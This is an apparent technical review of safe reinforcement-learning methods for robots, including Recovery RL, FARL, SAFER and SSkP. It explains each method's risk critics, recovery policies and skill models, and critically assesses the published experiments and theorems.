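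The risk exceeds the threshold of 0.25, so the recovery policy takes over. A gentler approach with a 10% chance of toppling a block would have a risk of $0.75 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1) \approx 0.14$, so the robot would carry it out.

The two settings also determine how early the recovery policy intervenes. A violation certain to happen in $k$ steps has a risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$, which is 0.32 at four steps and 0.24 at five. In this task, the recovery policy therefore has about four steps to prevent an otherwise certain violation. The published settings for the other tasks give it two to eight steps. In practice, Recovery RL therefore accounts for only the near future, although the equation covers all future steps.

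The recovery policy learns to choose the actions with the lowest predicted risk. One version is a neural network trained directly to minimize the critic's risk estimate, and another plans with a learned model of the environment. The switching rule checks only the task policy's proposed action against the threshold, not the recovery policy's, so in a state where every action is dangerous, the robot carries out whatever the recovery policy chooses.

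When the recovery policy overrules the task policy, Recovery RL relabels the data in the task policy's buffer, storing the proposed action with the result of the recovery action. This pairing is correct for training the task policy, because proposing a risky grab does lead to the gripper backing away. If the buffer stored the executed action instead, the task policy would learn nothing about the consequences of its proposal and might keep making the same one. Without this relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed the block task.

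### What Recovery RL achieved in 2020

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method in six simulated domains. In three, the agent steers a point around obstacles or through a maze, and in a fourth it navigates a maze that it sees only as images. The other two are the block task and a version of it with a second arm moving through the workspace. They compared the method with five earlier safe learning methods, and gave those with a safety critic the same recordings of violations.

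The main measure was the ratio of successes to violations, with 1 added to both counts. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. However, agents that differ greatly in both learning and safety can have similar ratios. An agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 1,000 successes and 99 violations scores about 10. The separate counts are more informative. Recovery RL had about as many successes as the best alternative, or more, in every domain except the one with the moving arm. It was also among the methods with the fewest violations in all six domains, although not always the safest.

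In the physical experiment, a da Vinci robot had to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was about three times as high as that of the next best method. However, the experiment compared it with only two other methods, one of which ignored safety, and ran each method only three times.

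On the block task, performance was much worse without offline training, when the critic and recovery policy had to learn from scratch online. Freezing both after offline training hurt performance far less. The full data set for this task had 20,000 transitions, 363 of them violations, but 1,000 transitions were enough for good performance. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained about 18.

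The remaining violations had different causes in different domains. In the maze and the standard block task, the recovery policy was already in control in 83% to 98% of cases, so the critic had detected the danger, though perhaps too late, and the recovery policy failed to prevent the violation. That share was only 27% to 55% with the moving arm and zero on the physical robot, where the critic missed the danger every time. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human when recovery is difficult. This would help when the critic detects the danger, but a human who waits for the critic's signal can't prevent violations the critic doesn't predict.

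### FARL adds a world model and a better starting policy

Recovery RL usually starts with an untrained task policy, which therefore proposes many dangerous actions. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) also separates the task policy from the recovery policy, but starts with a robot that can already do the task reasonably well and needs online training to improve. Its method, FARL, aims to prevent failures that require human intervention, such as a broken glass or a ball that rolls out of reach.

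The task policy learns with a procedure from *Uni-O4* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2023). Uni-O4 is built on proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(r A,\; \text{clip}(r, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_k(a \mid s)}$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better an action is than the average action of the current policy $\pi_k$ in that state. Clipping limits how much one update can change the policy. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the current policy picks a good action with probability 0.10, raising that probability above 0.12 does not increase the objective further.

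Uni-O4 first clones several policies from the recordings, with an extra term that encourages them to differ. It then improves them offline with PPO. From time to time, it simulates the old and new versions of each policy in a learned model of the environment and keeps the new one only if its estimated value is higher. Finally, ordinary online PPO starts from the best policy and its value function.

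Uni-O4 adds no pessimistic penalty, so it avoids the overly low value estimates that conservative critics have to correct online. In simulated locomotion tests by Lei and colleagues, its returns rose steadily during fine-tuning, while those of a standard off-policy algorithm dropped at first. But Uni-O4 doesn't use its recorded data during online training, and it has no mechanism to prevent dangerous exploration.

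FARL adds that protection with three separate kinds of demonstrations:

| Demonstrations | Amount per task in simulation | What they train |
|---|---|---|
| Task: mediocre runs by a trained agent | 20 runs | Task policy and world model |
| Recovery: scripted escapes from near-failures | 120 runs | Recovery policy |
| Failure: runs of the pre-trained policy with added noise | 20,000 to 200,000 transitions | World model |

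For each real-robot task, operators recorded 40 to 80 runs by remote control and spent 10 to 20 minutes on each kind of demonstration. To collect failure data, they steered the robot into failures it was likely to encounter on its own.

The world model compresses the current state into a latent vector $z$ and predicts how it changes after each action. It also predicts rewards and values, which Li and colleagues included partly to keep the model from overfitting to the failure patterns. Another output, $C_\theta$, predicts whether a step is a violation. Before the robot carries out an action, the model simulates the next $H$ steps and adds up the predicted violations:

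$$C_H = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\, C_\theta(z_i, a_i)\right]$$

Suppose it predicts a violation probability of 0 for the proposed action, 0.05 for the next and 0.3 for the one after. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$, the discounted total is $0 + 0.045 + 0.243 = 0.288$. This exceeds a threshold of 0.2, so with that threshold the recovery policy would act instead.

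FARL's world model predicts what will happen if the task policy keeps control for all $H$ steps. Recovery RL's critic instead estimates the risk when the task and recovery policies act together, so Recovery RL can allow an action that leads towards danger if the recovery policy is likely to fix the problem later. All else being equal, FARL should therefore intervene earlier, which is sensible if the recovery policy is unreliable but unnecessary if it is good.

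FARL also freezes the world model and the recovery policy during online training, because Li and colleagues considered the failure data too limited for further tuning. Unlike Recovery RL, it stores the executed recovery action without relabelling it. If that action has a high advantage, PPO makes the task policy more likely to choose it, so the task policy can learn directly from the recovery policy. The drawback is that PPO's objective assumes the current task policy chose every action, but the recovery policy chose these.

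### Fewer failures, but still many

Li and colleagues built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks, by adding failures to an existing robot benchmark. The robot has to push a puck or kick a ball without losing it over a boundary, push a fragile object around a wall, or push an object past a fragile vase. During a million steps of fine-tuning, FARL failed in 43.6% fewer episodes than Uni-O4 on average, and up to 65.8% fewer on a single task. Its returns were similar or higher.

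The table shows how many failure episodes remained. It also includes two variants in which Li and colleagues replaced one part of FARL. The first uses Recovery RL's critic instead of the world model's predictions. The second picks safe actions by planning with the world model instead of using a recovery policy.

| Task | FARL | With Recovery RL's critic | With a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck within a boundary | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
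| Ball within a boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile object and wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Fragile vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Both parts helped most in the ball task, where small errors grow quickly as the ball rolls. Using Recovery RL's critic there led to 92% more failure episodes, and using the planner led to 130% more. In the vase task, the differences are smaller than the standard deviation across FARL's runs (711), so they are weak evidence. The critic comparison tests only one component, so it does not show how the complete Recovery RL method would perform with the same pre-trained policy.

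Even with FARL, the robot failed hundreds or thousands of times. In the wall task, it had 3,393 failure episodes in a million steps, or one every 295 steps. At about five commands a second, the rate used for the real robot in the same study, that would be roughly one failure a minute. This is acceptable in a simulator but would be unworkable with real glass.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the pre-trained policy with three established safe learning algorithms, and FARL's returns were much higher. They attribute the gap to the other algorithms' objectives, which may push the policy away from what it learned offline. The published comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show whether the other algorithms had more or fewer failures than FARL.

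In the real-robot experiment, a robot arm pushed an object around a wall, pushed one past a flower that a person kept moving, and kicked a ball on uneven artificial turf. Each method trained for 50 episodes per task. FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average, but this figure counts steps spent in a failed state, not failed episodes. A robot that presses an object against the wall for ten steps adds ten to the count. Some of the reduction could therefore come from shorter failures rather than fewer ones.

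FARL's returns are less impressive than the summary suggests. Li and colleagues report that FARL raised performance by 11.3% on average, which matches its average increase over its own starting point. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 improved by 15.0%.

| Real-robot task | Uni-O4, before and after | FARL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 343 → 369 | 350 → 364 |
| Moving flower | 263 → 308 | 321 → 385 |
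| Ball | 513 → 616 | 579 → 639 |

FARL's final return was higher than the baseline's on two tasks, but so was its starting return. On the wall task, its final return was no better than the baseline's. The starting returns varied a lot, with standard deviations of more than 100, so the experiment doesn't show which method learns faster. It does provide reasonable evidence that a robot can spend much less time in failed states without losing much reward.

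### When safe actions earn more

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why preventing failures can improve returns. If $p$ is the average probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ is the chance that the recovery policy fails to give a safe one, then

$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}} \ge \Delta J_{\text{baseline}} + p\,\delta\,(1 - \epsilon_{\text{rec}}) - O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

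The last term is an error that shrinks as $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ does. With $p = 0.1$, $\delta = 2$ and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}} = 0.05$, the gain is 0.19 minus that error.

The theorem's result depends mostly on $\delta$, the amount by which the average advantage of safe actions exceeds that of risky ones. The theorem assumes that $\delta$ is positive, which is much of what it is meant to explain. The assumption is plausible in the ball task, since a ball that has left the field can no longer reach the goal. It fails when risky actions are a faster way to get reward, as with the self-driving car that is rewarded more for going faster. Similarly, if knocking over the vase doesn't reduce the reward or end the episode, the quickest route may go straight through it. Replacing risky actions then lowers the return, even though it is still the right thing to do.

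The proof sketch also has a gap because it assumes that safe actions are better than risky ones on average, but the recovery policy may choose safe actions that are worse than average. Suppose a risky push has an advantage of $-1$, a careful push has $+2$, and backing away has $-2$. The two safe actions average 0, so $\delta$ is 1 and the assumption holds. But a recovery policy that always backs away gets $-2$, which is worse than the risky push. This case is plausible because recovery demonstrations often show retreats.

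The theorem also does not show that the task policy learns more with FARL than with the baseline. The proof sketch sets the baseline's improvement equal to the average advantage of the task policy's own actions, which is zero by definition if the advantages are exact. The inequality therefore compares only the actions that the robot carries out under the two methods. It also puts no limit on the number of violations, so the evidence for FARL's safety comes from its experiments, unlike that for methods whose fallback policy comes with a proof.

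### Where the examples of failure come from

If a data set contains no violations, $c_t = 0$ in every transition, and a safety critic that assigns zero risk to every action satisfies its training equation perfectly. More data without violations doesn't help. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025) note in *V-OCBF* that existing offline methods for safe learning often struggle when unsafe transitions are rare or missing.

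Recovery RL and FARL collect examples of failures by causing them on purpose. For Recovery RL's navigation tasks, a simple controller placed the agent at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. On the physical robot, this produced 649 violations in 6,000 transitions. In the block tasks, the controller moved the gripper towards the target and added noise near the blocks so that some would topple. The data doesn't have to show the task being completed, and one dataset could in principle serve several tasks in the same workspace.

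Counts of online failures leave out these recorded ones. If a recorded collision does as much damage as one during training, a fair comparison should include both. Staging a failure can do less damage because a person can control the speed or substitute a sturdy object. In FARL's wall task, for example, the object was only assumed to be fragile. However, a plastic stand-in slides and tips differently from a wine glass, so a critic trained on one may be inaccurate for the other. Some failures, such as a fall down the stairs, may have no harmless version to record.

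The recorded failures also need to resemble the ones the agent is about to encounter. FARL's noisy runs of its pre-trained policy achieve this well at the start of fine-tuning. As the policy improves, it may reach new states and fail in new ways, and FARL's frozen world model cannot learn from these failures. Recovery RL keeps updating its critic, but the agent has to experience a new kind of violation before the critic can learn to predict it.

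Recovery data can also come from ordinary logs. In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) adapted Recovery RL to train both of its policies without online interaction. From a mixture of expert and random runs, they selected those that reached the goal but entered an unsafe area on the way, because these contain both the danger and a way out. They also removed the cost of the last unsafe step before the robot escaped, so that the critic would favour the way out.

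In a simulated pick-and-place task with an obstacle, their method succeeded in 94.6% of runs with an average cost of 0.87 when all the data came from experts. GoFAR, a method without a safety mechanism, succeeded in 91.6% with an average cost of 2.97. When half the data was replaced with random behaviour, the average cost rose to 1.41 for their method and 4.53 for GoFAR. This kind of filtering works only if a robot can enter an unsafe area and leave it again. Logs contain no examples of recovery from irreversible failures, such as breaking a glass.

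Larger collections of failures are starting to appear. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* presents a data set of 5,202 real-world robot runs, with questions and answers for training models to diagnose failures. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, use a multimodal language model to search videos of a robot's work for states that it can't handle, so operators spend less time guessing what might fail. The operators then record "reset" skills for those states. *FAR* (2026) skips the recording stage and adapts the policy after each failed attempt, without resetting the scene. This suits recoverable failures, such as knocking over a can that the robot can still pick up, but it doesn't protect against an irreversible first failure.

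A designer can also replace some of the examples with a measure of distance from failure. Tayal and colleagues use a function $\ell(x)$ that is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones, such as the distance to an obstacle's surface. For a recorded run, the basic idea is to give each state the lowest value that the run reaches from there on:

$$B(x_t) = \min\{\ell(x_t),\, B(x_{t+1})\}$$

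Suppose a vehicle is 2 m from an obstacle, then 0.5 m, then 1 m. The three states get values of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The first value shows that the vehicle was heading for a near miss. A safety critic with yes-or-no costs would learn nothing from this run because the vehicle never crashed.

Their full method adds a discount, gives more weight to the safer outcomes in the data, and uses the result to make the smallest possible corrections to a policy's actions. In a simulated driving task, it raised the share of episodes without a collision from 48.9% for a cloned policy to 98.3%. The cloned policy's poor record suggests that the data included much unsafe driving, so this is not a test of learning from safe runs alone. The method also again requires someone to define failure, as SAVED does, and for a toppling block seen through a camera, a distance is even harder to define than a yes-or-no label.

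## Skill models trained to tell safe behaviour from unsafe

Recovery RL and FARL let the agent propose any action and override it if its predicted risk is too high. A designer can also try to make the skills themselves safer, so that the agent has fewer dangerous options. Training the skill model only on runs that were both safe and successful is the obvious way to do this, but it can have the opposite effect.

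### How safe recordings can produce unsafe skills

*SAFER* (Slack, Chow and colleagues, 2022) studied the problem in PARROT, an earlier method whose skill model is a normalising flow, a network that turns a random vector $z$ from a standard normal distribution into an action. The network can also be run backwards, from an action to its $z$, so it gives an exact probability density for any action in any state. Slack and colleagues trained PARROT on safe, successful grasping runs and found that it often assigned a high density to unsafe actions in held-out data.

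Training raises the density the model assigns to recorded actions, but it does not specify how low the density of any particular unrecorded action should be. If the developer removes all unsafe runs, every unsafe action is unfamiliar to the model. Generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to data like their training set. An agent that explores with the model's most likely actions may therefore try dangerous ones early, which is consistent with PARROT's violations peaking at the start of online training.

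Other ways of learning from safe data have the same weakness. In an example from *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017), every demonstration reached the goal without entering an unsafe region, but the policy learned from them had an 82.6% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) warns that a policy fitted only to safe data can still act unsafely. It uses such a policy to constrain offline training instead of running the policy itself.

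Putting the unsafe runs back without labels does not help either. When Slack and colleagues trained PARROT on all successful runs, safe or not, it committed more violations per step because it also learned to imitate the unsafe actions.

### Contrastive training and the safety variable

SAFER, short for "safety skill priors", trains on both kinds of data but treats them differently. It raises the density of safe actions from successful runs and lowers that of actions labelled unsafe:

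$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q(c \mid \Lambda)}\left[\log p(a \mid s, c) - \lambda \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, c)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(c \mid \Lambda)\,\|\,p(c)\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training lowers the likelihood of unsafe actions. Slack and colleagues tried only 0.0001 and 0.00001. At 0.0001, making an unsafe action a thousand times less likely improves the objective by only 0.0007. But the logarithm has no lower limit, so the objective keeps improving as the density of unsafe actions approaches zero. This can make training unstable, so SAFER freezes the logarithmic term if it starts to diverge.

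The other new element is the safety variable $c$, a vector of eight numbers that summarises what matters for safety in the current situation. A network $q$ infers $c$ from $\Lambda$, a window of the last 16 states. The window helps because the current camera image may not show everything the robot has to avoid. For example, if a person has just walked behind a cupboard, earlier images still show where they went. The KL term keeps the inferred values close to a fixed distribution $p(c)$.

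Slack and colleagues derive this objective from a limit on the chance that an unsafe action gets a density above some threshold. They first replace that chance with a simpler upper bound, which gives a penalty on the density itself, and then replace the density with its logarithm for numerical stability. Since $\log x$ is smaller than $x$, this shrinks the penalty, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be the lower bound on the original objective stated in their proposition. The training rule is still sensible, but experiments have to show that it works.

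### Limiting the skills available online

The skill model stays fixed during online training. At each step, SAFER infers $c$ from recent states, the high-level policy picks a latent vector $z$, and the flow decodes it into an action $a = f(z; s, c)$. Each latent vector stands for one action, rather than ten as in SPiRL, so the robot can react at every step, but the policy has to make as many decisions as it would without skills.

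SAFER also restricts every component of $z$ to a range from $-\eta$ to $\eta$. It sets the range from the labelled recordings:

1. It runs the flow backwards to find the $z$ of each recorded action, safe or unsafe.
2. It starts with a wide range and counts the safe and unsafe actions inside it.
3. It narrows the range until the unsafe share is no higher than a chosen limit.

Suppose $z$ has one component, and the range from $-2$ to $2$ contains 800 safe actions and 200 unsafe ones, so 20% are unsafe. The range from $-1.5$ to $1.5$ contains 680 safe actions and 120 unsafe ones, which meets a limit of 15%. With $\eta = 1.5$, the policy loses access to the outer 13% of the normal distribution. The range of $z$ is the same everywhere, but the actions it contains depend on the state and on $c$. The same $z$ might decode to a quick reach in an empty room and a slower one after a person has walked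 past.

Slack and colleagues prove that some value of $\eta$ excludes every unsafe action. Their proof assumes that each state has at least one safe action, and that the skill model gives all safe actions a much higher density than any unsafe action, in every state and for every value of $c$.

Both assumptions are strong. A car going too fast to stop before a wall may soon have no safe action left. The assumption about densities is close to what training was supposed to achieve, and a finite data set can't confirm it for states outside the data.

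The proof sketch also has a gap, because the low density of unsafe actions does not imply that they lie far from $z = 0$. An action's density is the normal density of $z$ multiplied by a factor for how much the flow squeezes actions together around that point. At $z = 2$ the normal density is 0.054. If the flow squeezes actions together tenfold there, the action's density is 0.54, higher than the 0.40 of an action at $z = 0$ with no squeezing. A likely, safe action can therefore lie farther from zero than an unlikely, unsafe one.

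The experiments also used a much weaker limit than the theorem. It allowed 15% of actions to be unsafe, or up to 7,500 violations in 50,000 steps.

### SAFER on tasks modelled on Operation

Slack and colleagues built 40 simulated versions of the board game Operation. In each, a robot arm has to lift an object out of a box using images from a fixed camera, and any step in which the arm touches the box is a violation. A scripted controller with random noise produced a million steps of recordings, with each step labelled for safety and for whether the run succeeded.

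The researchers then trained agents for 50,000 steps on six of the harder tasks. They collected the recordings from the same set of 40 tasks, so the skill model may already have been trained on these six, which would make the test of generalisation easier. The agents received a reward only for the task and no penalty for violations. The table compares SAFER with PARROT, trained on recordings of safe, successful attempts, and with soft actor-critic, trained without recordings.

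| Task | Success: no recordings | Success: PARROT | Success: SAFER | Violations: no recordings | Violations: PARROT | Violations: SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 21.0% | 2,045 | 6,332 | 610 |
| 2 | 0% | 12.8% | 87.4% | 876 | 307 | 51 |
| 3 | 0% | 25.7% | 89.3% | 1,055 | 13 | 10 |
| 4 | 0% | 16.1% | 28.1% | 2,736 | 541 | 455 |
| 5 | 0% | 33.9% | 54.4% | 2,188 | 2,414 | 1,707 |
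| 6 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 83.3% | 756 | 932 | 7 |

SAFER had the highest success rate and the fewest violations on every task. On Tasks 3 and 4, however, the difference in violations between SAFER and PARROT was far smaller than the variation between runs. On Task 5, SAFER still touched the box in 3.4% of steps.

PARROT's results support a narrower claim about success-only data than the warning at the start of the paper. PARROT committed about three times as many violations as the agent without recordings on Task 1, and slightly more on Tasks 5 and 6, where the differences were within the spread between runs. It committed far fewer on the other three tasks. Safe recordings can therefore make exploration either more dangerous or much less dangerous, and a developer may not know which until the robot starts to act.

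SAFER needed both of its additions, the safety variable and the contrastive term. Without the contrastive term, it had more violations than PARROT on five of the six tasks. Without the safety variable, its success rate never rose above 10% on the two tasks Slack and colleagues tested.

They also tested the range limit by sampling random actions from the skill model, and found that the share of unsafe actions generally agreed with the chosen limits. This is evidence that the limits carry over from the recordings to the test tasks. It is weaker evidence of safety, because every method in the comparison, including the agent without recordings, averaged fewer violations than the 7,500 that a 15% limit would allow. Tightening the range on Task 5 reduced violations but made the task unsolvable, because the remaining actions were not enough to finish it.

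SAFER's higher success rates are probably due to the tasks as well as the method. Touching the box often means the grasp is badly aligned, so removing unsafe actions also removes many useless ones. Slack and colleagues offer a similar explanation. As with FARL, the benefit may not carry over to tasks where risky actions earn more reward.

SAFER needs a large set of well-labelled recordings, including enough unsafe ones, and Slack and colleagues name this requirement as its main limitation. The skill model is fixed, so it can't learn about dangers that appear only during online training.

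### Learning risk when most of the data has no reliable label

A fall is easy to label, but the earlier decisions that caused it are harder to identify. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) addresses this problem with Safe Skill Planning (SSkP). SSkP learns ten-step skills and a skill prior as SPiRL does, then trains a separate network to predict the risk of using a skill $z$ in a state $s$.

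Suppose a robot falls at step 50 of a recording. SSkP labels the state-skill pairs from steps 40 to 49 as positive, meaning dangerous, because a violation follows each of them within ten steps. It leaves all the other pairs unlabelled. The pair at step 38 might be harmless, or the robot might already have been tipping over with no way to recover. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call such a state irrecoverable in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, and give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but can no longer stop in time. An ordinary classifier would learn that the car is still safe then.

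Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning avoids this by treating the unlabelled data as a mixture of safe and dangerous pairs. If a share $\kappa$ of the pairs is dangerous, the safe pairs' contribution to the average loss equals the average loss from labelling the whole mixture safe, minus $\kappa$ times the average loss from labelling dangerous pairs safe. This makes it possible to estimate the classifier's error on safe pairs without any confirmed safe examples.

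SSkP uses a version of this loss that Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*:

$$L = \kappa L^{1}(D_p) + \max\left(0,\; L^{0}(D_u) - \kappa L^{0}(D_p)\right)$$

$D_p$ contains the positive pairs and $D_u$ the unlabelled ones. $L^1$ is the average of $-\log P$, the loss for a predicted risk $P$ when the correct answer is "dangerous". $L^0$ is the average of $-\log(1-P)$, the loss when the correct answer is "safe".

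Suppose the share of dangerous pairs is 0.1. The loss on the positives is 0.3, the loss from treating unlabelled pairs as safe is 0.25, and the loss from treating the positives as safe is 1.5. Then

$$L = 0.1 \times 0.3 + \max(0,\; 0.25 - 0.1 \times 1.5) = 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.13$$

The correction subtracts 0.15 from the unlabelled loss of 0.25 to remove the expected contribution of dangerous pairs hidden among the unlabelled ones. If the unlabelled loss fell to 0.12, the difference would be $-0.03$, and the maximum would replace it with zero.

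This floor prevents one kind of overfitting. A flexible network can memorise the positives and predict a risk of almost 1 for each of them, which makes $L^0(D_p)$ very large. Without the floor, the total loss then keeps falling below zero while predictions on new data get worse. Kiryo and colleagues showed this by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled images. The error on new images eventually rose when they trained without the floor. The network trained with the floor finished with a lower error than one trained on 100 positives and 50 confirmed negatives.

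Their theory assumes that the unlabelled data is a random sample of all pairs, including dangerous ones, but SSkP first removes the labelled positives. If 10% of all pairs are dangerous and three quarters of those are labelled, only about 2.7% of the unlabelled pairs are dangerous. Subtracting 10% then overcorrects and biases the predictor towards rating skills as risky. The theory also assumes that the labelled positives are typical of all dangerous pairs, whereas SSkP's come from the last ten steps before a violation. The dangerous pairs it most needs to infer, such as those from an early loss of balance, may look quite different.

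A more serious difficulty is how SSkP pairs states with skills. The last few actions before a fall are too few to encode as a ten-step skill, so SSkP doesn't encode the recorded actions. Instead, it pairs each recorded state with a plausible skill from the skill prior, which depends only on the state. The label, however, records what happened after the robot's real actions, so once the state is known, the skill gives no further information about whether the robot fell. The predictor can therefore learn from the recordings which states are dangerous, but it has to learn mostly online which of two skills is safer in the same state.

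Other methods use different labelled data. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats safe demonstrations as the labelled class and the learning policy's own runs as unlabelled. *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) use a small set of runs known to be undesirable and a large mixed set to infer safety and train a policy entirely offline. They need labels only for whole runs, which are easier to provide than SAFER's labels for individual actions.

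### Searching for a low-risk skill

Before every skill, SSkP searches for one with a low predicted risk. It uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples options and moves the sampling distribution towards the best:

1. The policy supplies a normal distribution over skills for the current state.
2. SSkP samples 512 skills from it and predicts the risk of each.
3. It keeps the 64 with the lowest risk and computes their mean and variance.
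4. It samples the next 512 skills from a normal distribution with that mean and variance.
5. After six rounds, it samples one skill from the final distribution, and the robot carries it out.

Suppose the search samples four one-dimensional skills, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, with predicted risks of 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. If it keeps the two safest, the new mean is 0.35 and the new standard deviation is 0.15, so the next samples will mostly lie between 0.05 and 0.65.

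Recovery RL intervenes only above a risk threshold, but SSkP runs its search every time, even if all the policy's proposals are safe. The search also ignores reward, which influences the choice only through the starting distribution that the policy provides. If a running robot is least likely to fall when it barely moves, six rounds of selection will push it towards barely moving.

The search can also exploit errors in the predictor, much as a policy exploits an action whose value is overestimated. It evaluates 3,072 skills for each decision and favours those with the lowest predicted risks, some of which will be too low. Zhang and Guo report that predicted risk fell over the six rounds on all four test robots, which confirms that the search works as an optimiser. However, the same network guided the search and measured the improvement, so the result doesn't show that the real risk fell by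 the same amount.

Online experience can correct some of these errors. If the robot commits a violation while carrying out a skill, SSkP adds the starting state and the skill to the positives; otherwise it adds them to the unlabelled set. It also adds each intermediate state to the same set, paired with a skill drawn from the prior. A completed ten-step skill gives ten pairs, but only one of them contains the skill the robot used. The predictor trains on the enlarged data after every episode, and the policy trains with SPiRL's KL penalty.

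The online labels are less complete than the offline ones. If a robot falls on the second step of a new skill, only the pairs from that skill become positives. The eight steps before that skill also led to the fall, but their pairs are already in the unlabelled set. PU learning is designed to tolerate positives in the unlabelled set, so this may do little harm. As with Recovery RL's critic, though, the robot has to fall again to produce more positives.

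### SSkP on four simulated robots

Zhang and Guo tested SSkP on four simulated robots introduced by Thomas and colleagues: a four-legged Ant, a two-legged Cheetah, a one-legged Hopper and a Humanoid. The robots earn reward mainly for moving forward. An episode ends if the robot falls over or, for the Cheetah, if its head touches the ground. They trained each method five times per robot, for a million online steps each time.

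The comparison included Recovery RL, CPQ and SMBPO. CPQ first trains a policy on the recordings and penalises actions that its cost critic classifies as unsafe. SMBPO, by Thomas and colleagues, learns a model of the robot's movements online, simulates a few steps ahead and heavily penalises predicted violations.

To summarise the results, Zhang and Guo divide the average reward per step by the total number of violations and multiply by 1,000. A higher score is better.

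| Robot | SSkP | Recovery RL | CPQ | SMBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 23.54 ± 15.96 | 13.12 ± 13.20 | 11.80 ± 2.17 | 28.68 ± 16.74 |
| Cheetah | 173.72 ± 28.66 | 146.30 ± 21.98 | 92.25 ± 44.68 | 147.00 ± 37.63 |
| Hopper | 8.86 ± 1.93 | 7.10 ± 1.91 | 6.21 ± 0.71 | 5.74 ± 1.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.72 ± 0.34 | 0.71 ± 0.24 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.10 |

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that SSkP "consistently outperforms" earlier methods. SMBPO has the highest score in Ant, and SSkP's lead over Recovery RL in Humanoid is 0.72 to 0.71. SSkP's error range overlaps the other method's in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all four with Recovery RL. If the ranges are standard deviations over five runs, the difference between SSkP and Recovery RL is not statistically significant on any robot in a t-test. SSkP's clearest advantages are over CPQ in Cheetah and over CPQ and SMBPO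 in Hopper.

The number of runs is uncertain. In the paper's preprint, Zhang and Guo (2025) report the same averages for all 16 entries but describe them as averages over three runs. Two additional runs would normally change at least some of the averages.

The ablations, run in Ant and Hopper, are better evidence that the risk predictor helps. Without it, SSkP still had its learned skills but earned much less reward for the same number of violations. A simpler search, which sampled 512 skills once and took the one with the lowest predicted risk, did better than the version without the predictor but worse than the full search. The simpler search may do worse because the single lowest prediction is especially likely to be wrong, while the full search looks for a region where many skills have low predicted risk.

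SSkP also needs a fair amount of data. With the full 100,000 recorded transitions, its score in Ant was 23.54. It fell to 19.30 with half the data, 15.09 with a fifth and 10.06 with a tenth. In Hopper it fell from 8.86 to 4.94, below the scores of all three competitors in the main comparison. The Ant scores vary widely between runs, but the steady decline on both robots is unlikely to be chance. Since the skills and the predictor are trained on the same recordings, the test doesn't show which is affected more by having less data. Zhang and Guo didn't reduce the data for Recovery RL, so the test also doesn't show which method needs less.

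The recordings came from an SMBPO agent that had trained for ten million steps, ten times the online budget in the comparison. The violation counts exclude any falls during that training. SSkP looks attractive if such recordings already exist, but a developer who had to produce them would first have to train a capable agent for the same robot, and could then use that agent instead.

### What a ratio of reward to violations conceals

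Like Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations, this score combines learning and safety in one number, so an agent that learns poorly but commits few violations can score well.

Zhang and Guo say that CPQ failed to learn a good policy on any robot, yet it scored higher than SMBPO in Hopper and about 90% as high as Recovery RL in Ant. They say that SMBPO also learned poorly in Ant, although it had the highest score there. That score is a fair objection to the claim of consistent superiority, but it doesn't make SMBPO the better choice for someone who needs the robot to walk.

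The score also depends on the length of training, because it uses the average reward per step but the total number of violations. If an agent keeps earning 2 points per step and commits 100 violations every million steps, its score is 20 after one million steps and 10 after two, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only between runs of equal length.

Averaging the score over several runs also distorts it, because a run with very few violations can dominate the average. Suppose two runs each earn 1 point per step, one with 20 violations and the other with 100. Their scores are 50 and 10, which average 30, but dividing their average reward by their average number of violations gives 16.7. A run with no violations would have no defined score.

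Zhang and Guo's appendix plots reward and violations separately, which makes the results easier to interpret. SSkP earned the most reward in Ant, Hopper and Humanoid and about as much as Recovery RL and SMBPO in Cheetah. CPQ had the fewest violations throughout. Among the other methods, SSkP had only about as few violations as the next best in Cheetah, Hopper and Humanoid. With help from the recordings, SSkP learned faster than its competitors or about as fast on those three robots, but there is little sign that it fell less often.

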